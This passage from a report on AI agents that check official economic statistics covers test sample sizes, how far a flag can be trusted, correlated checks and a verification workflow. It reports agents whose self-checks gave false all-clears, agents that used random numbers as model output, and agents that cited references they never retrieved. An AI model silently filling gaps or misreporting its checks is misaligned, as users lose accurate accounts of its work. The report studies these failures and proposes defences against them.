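Here p is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80 percent chance of finding a difference that really exists. For rates of 60 and 80 percent, p is 0.7 and n is 82. Smaller differences need many more accounts:

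| Rates to tell apart | Accounts per condition |
|---|---|
| Detection of 50% and 80% | 39 |
| Detection of 60% and 80% | 82 |
| Detection of 70% and 80% | 294 |
| False alarms of 5% and 15% | 141 |

For the raised total, the designer needs only 21 accounts in each of the eight combinations, not 82. That makes 168 accounts, of which 84 carry the official label and 84 don't. The same accounts can be used to compare the two requests, and to compare runs with and without outside data. For the lowered deflator, the designer needs twice as many accounts in each of the four combinations with outside data, because an agent can't detect it in the other four.

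This design uses few accounts, so it can only measure each effect on average. To find out whether, for example, the official label matters more when nobody asks for a check, the designer would need about four times as many accounts, assuming the effect is the same size.

Each account should cover a different country. Ten runs on the same country show how consistent an agent is, but they don't count as ten cases, because the agent may fail all ten for the same reason.

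### What a flag means

Even a good detection rate doesn't tell the user how likely a flagged figure is to be false, because this also depends on how common falsification is. Suppose that one series in ten is falsified, and that a test flags 80 percent of falsified series and 10 percent of honest ones. Among 1,000 series, the results would be:

| | Falsified | Honest | Share falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
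| All series | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Flagged by one test | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Flagged by two independent tests | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Flagged by the first test but not the second | 16 | 81 | 16% |
| Flagged by neither | 4 | 729 | 0.5% |

More than half of the series flagged by a single test are honest. A second, independent flag raises the probability of falsification to 88 percent, and a clean second result lowers it to 16 percent. The calculation is easier with odds:

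odds after a flag = odds before × detection rate / false alarm rate

The odds start at 1 to 9. Each flag multiplies them by 8, which gives 8 to 9 after one flag and 64 to 9 after two.

A flag from one of the worst models in Panda's test is weak evidence of falsification. If a model flags every falsified series and 95 percent of the honest ones, its flag raises the probability of falsification only from 10 to 10.5 percent.

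Nobody knows how common falsification is. If one series in 50 were false, one flag would mean a 14 percent chance of falsification, and two independent flags would mean 57 percent. If half were false, one flag would mean 89 percent. Other evidence can justify a higher initial estimate of the chance that a series is false. When a government has just dismissed the official in charge of the price index, as Argentina's did in 2007, an analyst should start well above the average for all countries.

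### When two flags count as one

The 88 percent figure is right only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that the second test flags half of the honest series that the first wrongly flagged, rather than 10 percent, and 90 percent of the falsified series that the first caught. Of the 1,000 series, 72 falsified and 45 honest ones then get two flags, so a series with two flags has a 62 percent probability of being falsified. If the second test always gives the same result as the first, that probability stays at 47 percent.

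Tests can depend on each other because they use the same number. For Marenia, the components add up to 107, and combining that total with the published real growth implies falling prices. Both results come from the same gap of 5, so they are one problem. A single real event can also affect several tests. If an economy shifts from steel to software, electricity use and rail freight both grow more slowly than GDP, and both would raise a false alarm. Supermarket prices and trading partners' export records have less in common, so agreement between them is more informative.

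Asking a second language model doesn't provide an independent test either. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), four agents built on different models estimated US indicators shortly before their release. For each of three releases compared in the paper, the four estimates were either all too high or all too low. For industrial production, all four agents were also wrong about whether it rose or fell. These cases were chosen to illustrate shared errors, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

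Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *FinVeriQA*, measured the problem directly. They took 60 questions about company filings and changed the key figure in the relevant passage by 18 or 27 percent. The language model Mistral 7B read the passage and answered each question five times. The researchers recorded how far the five answers agreed and whether the majority was right:

| | Correct passage | Altered passage |
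|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the five answers | 55% | 59% |
| Majority answer correct | 50% | 0% |

Agreement stayed about the same while accuracy fell to zero, because all five answers came from the same wrong number. Rajpurohit and colleagues then tried two ways of catching the wrong answers:

| Check | Mistral 7B | DeepSeek-R1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the figure in the passage that the model read? | 35% caught | 68% caught |
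| Is the figure in the original, unaltered passage? | 77% caught | 90% caught |

The first check can't catch an answer that repeats the altered figure, so it presumably caught only answers that departed from the passage. DeepSeek-R1-8B, which reasons before it answers, did no better at recovering the true figure, with 3 percent of its majority answers correct. It answered only 40 questions, so its results aren't directly comparable. Both models are small and made many mistakes even with correct passages. The second check had the correct passage to compare with, so 77 and 90 percent are a best case.

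When an official statistic has been falsified, the original document contains the false number too, so an independent check has to use data that somebody else collected.

When someone asked the researchers' own system how Nvidia's revenue had changed, it answered with sample figures for AMD, another chip company. The system's automatic check covered only the numbers, and it approved the answer because they all matched the system's notes. For national statistics, the check should therefore compare the country, series and period as well as the number.

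### How far an agent can trust its own checks

Telling an agent to check its work doesn't guarantee much, as the experiments with verification prompts and repeated attempts showed. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that complete tasks on a computer's command line. They identified the point at which each agent had its first complete solution, tested whether that solution was correct, and compared the result with what the agent's own checks concluded. The averages were:

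| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agent checked its solution | 99.5% |
| Checks found the error in a wrong solution | 61.4% |
| Agent repaired an error it had found | 49.4% |
| Solution was wrong when the checks reported an error | 92.7% |
| Solution was correct when the checks reported no error | 51.5% |

The agents almost always checked their solutions, but they caught and repaired only about 30% of the wrong ones. When the checks found no errors, the solution was still wrong almost half the time.

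The reliability of an agent's warnings and all-clears also depends on how much of the work it checks is correct. Warnings were more reliable than all-clears in this test, but the averages imply that only about three in ten first solutions were correct. If nine in ten had been correct and the checks had worked equally well, only about 41 percent of reported errors would have been real, while about 95 percent of all-clears would have been right. Official statistics may be closer to this second case, so an agent's warning about a national figure should be checked before anyone acts on it.

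The tasks in this study were also easier to check than official statistics, because the agent could run its solution and see what happened. An agent can't test a country's economic figures that way, so a user should ask to see each check with its inputs and result, instead of accepting a statement that all checks passed.

### A workflow for the agent

These findings suggest the following order of work:

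1. The agent settles which series, unit, period and vintage the question requires. It retrieves the figure from the office's own database and saves its provenance, the record of where the figure came from.
2. It runs the internal checks, then a digit test if there are hundreds of suitable figures, and then the comparisons with outside data. It lists the checks that it couldn't run.
3. If it finds a conflict, it searches the office's notes for an innocent explanation, such as a revision or a missing component.
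4. It looks for evidence from another producer and notes what that evidence has in common with the official figure.
5. It leaves gaps empty or fills them with a labelled estimate that has a stated method and range.
6. It reports the official figure, the conflict and its size, and what remains unexplained.

An ordinary program should enforce as many of these steps as possible. Recalculating the agent's sums is the easiest to automate, but it would catch few mistakes. In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 190 wrong answers by financial agents by cause, and no person checked the sorting. It attributed 76 percent to evidence that was missing, was wrong or didn't support the answer, 17 percent to a wrong definition or method, and only 1 percent to errors of arithmetic or accounting.

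Their own system therefore concentrates on evidence. A language model extracts each number with a quotation from the source, and a program discards any quotation that doesn't appear there. The system then accepts the answer, rejects it, or abstains if evidence is missing. In a test on financial agents' answers, the system reached a decision on 81 percent of the answers. Of those it accepted, 77 percent were correct, compared with 56 percent for a language model acting as judge. An agent that checks official statistics also needs the option to abstain, so that users don't mistake "not checked" for "no conflict found".

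*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a way to catch figures that change between the database and the final text. Each retrieved figure gets an identifier linked to its indicator, country, period, unit and dataset version. The language model has to attach this identifier whenever it writes the number. Before the user sees the text, a separate program compares the written number with the retrieved figure and marks it as verified only if they match, though the rules can allow rounding. A number without an identifier gets no mark, even if it is correct.

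Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, says the mark doesn't make the data true. Marenia's 7.7 percent would get the mark. A label such as "matches the published figure" would therefore be safer than "verified", which readers could take as a judgment on the statistic itself.

A program also enforces the ban on silently filling gaps better than an instruction does. After Kuznetsov and colleagues caught agents using random numbers as model output, they added a check that stops the run when it finds this pattern in the code, and it has since been triggered in real use. They also compare every reference with the sources the agent retrieved, because in one literature review 7 of 21 references had never appeared in its search results. Such checks can catch small additions too. One of their agents wrote that an inland city was "approximately 392 kilometres" from the coast, which was roughly right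 but wasn't in its data.

### How to word the findings

An agent should write that a figure is "inconsistent with" other evidence unless somebody has shown intent. Words such as "manipulated" and "cooked" also claim intent. The wording should depend on the evidence:

| Evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| The components add up to 107 and the total is 112 | The published total is inconsistent with the published components |
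| Night lights imply 3% growth, with a large margin of error | Night lights neither confirm nor contradict the official rate |
| Autocracies overstate growth on average | This average doesn't show whether Marenia overstated its growth |
| An official investigation found falsification | The investigation found that officials falsified statistics |

Liaoning meets the standard in the last line because disciplinary records describe its Party secretary's involvement in falsifying statistics. An agent can write that officials there falsified figures, and it should cite the investigation. The agent still needs separate evidence for any estimate of the province's true GDP.

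The agent shouldn't attach a probability such as 47 percent to its finding. Nobody has measured how often agents detect falsified national accounts or raise false alarms about genuine ones, so the agent would be inventing the number.

For Marenia, a good answer could read:

> The statistical office reports real growth of 7.7 percent in year 2. It published a GDP of 112 billion, but the spending components in its own accounts add up to 107 billion. With the official deflator, the components imply growth of 2.9 percent. I found no explanation for the difference, which could come from a revision, a missing component, an error or a deliberate change. I had no independent price data, so I could not test the deflator.
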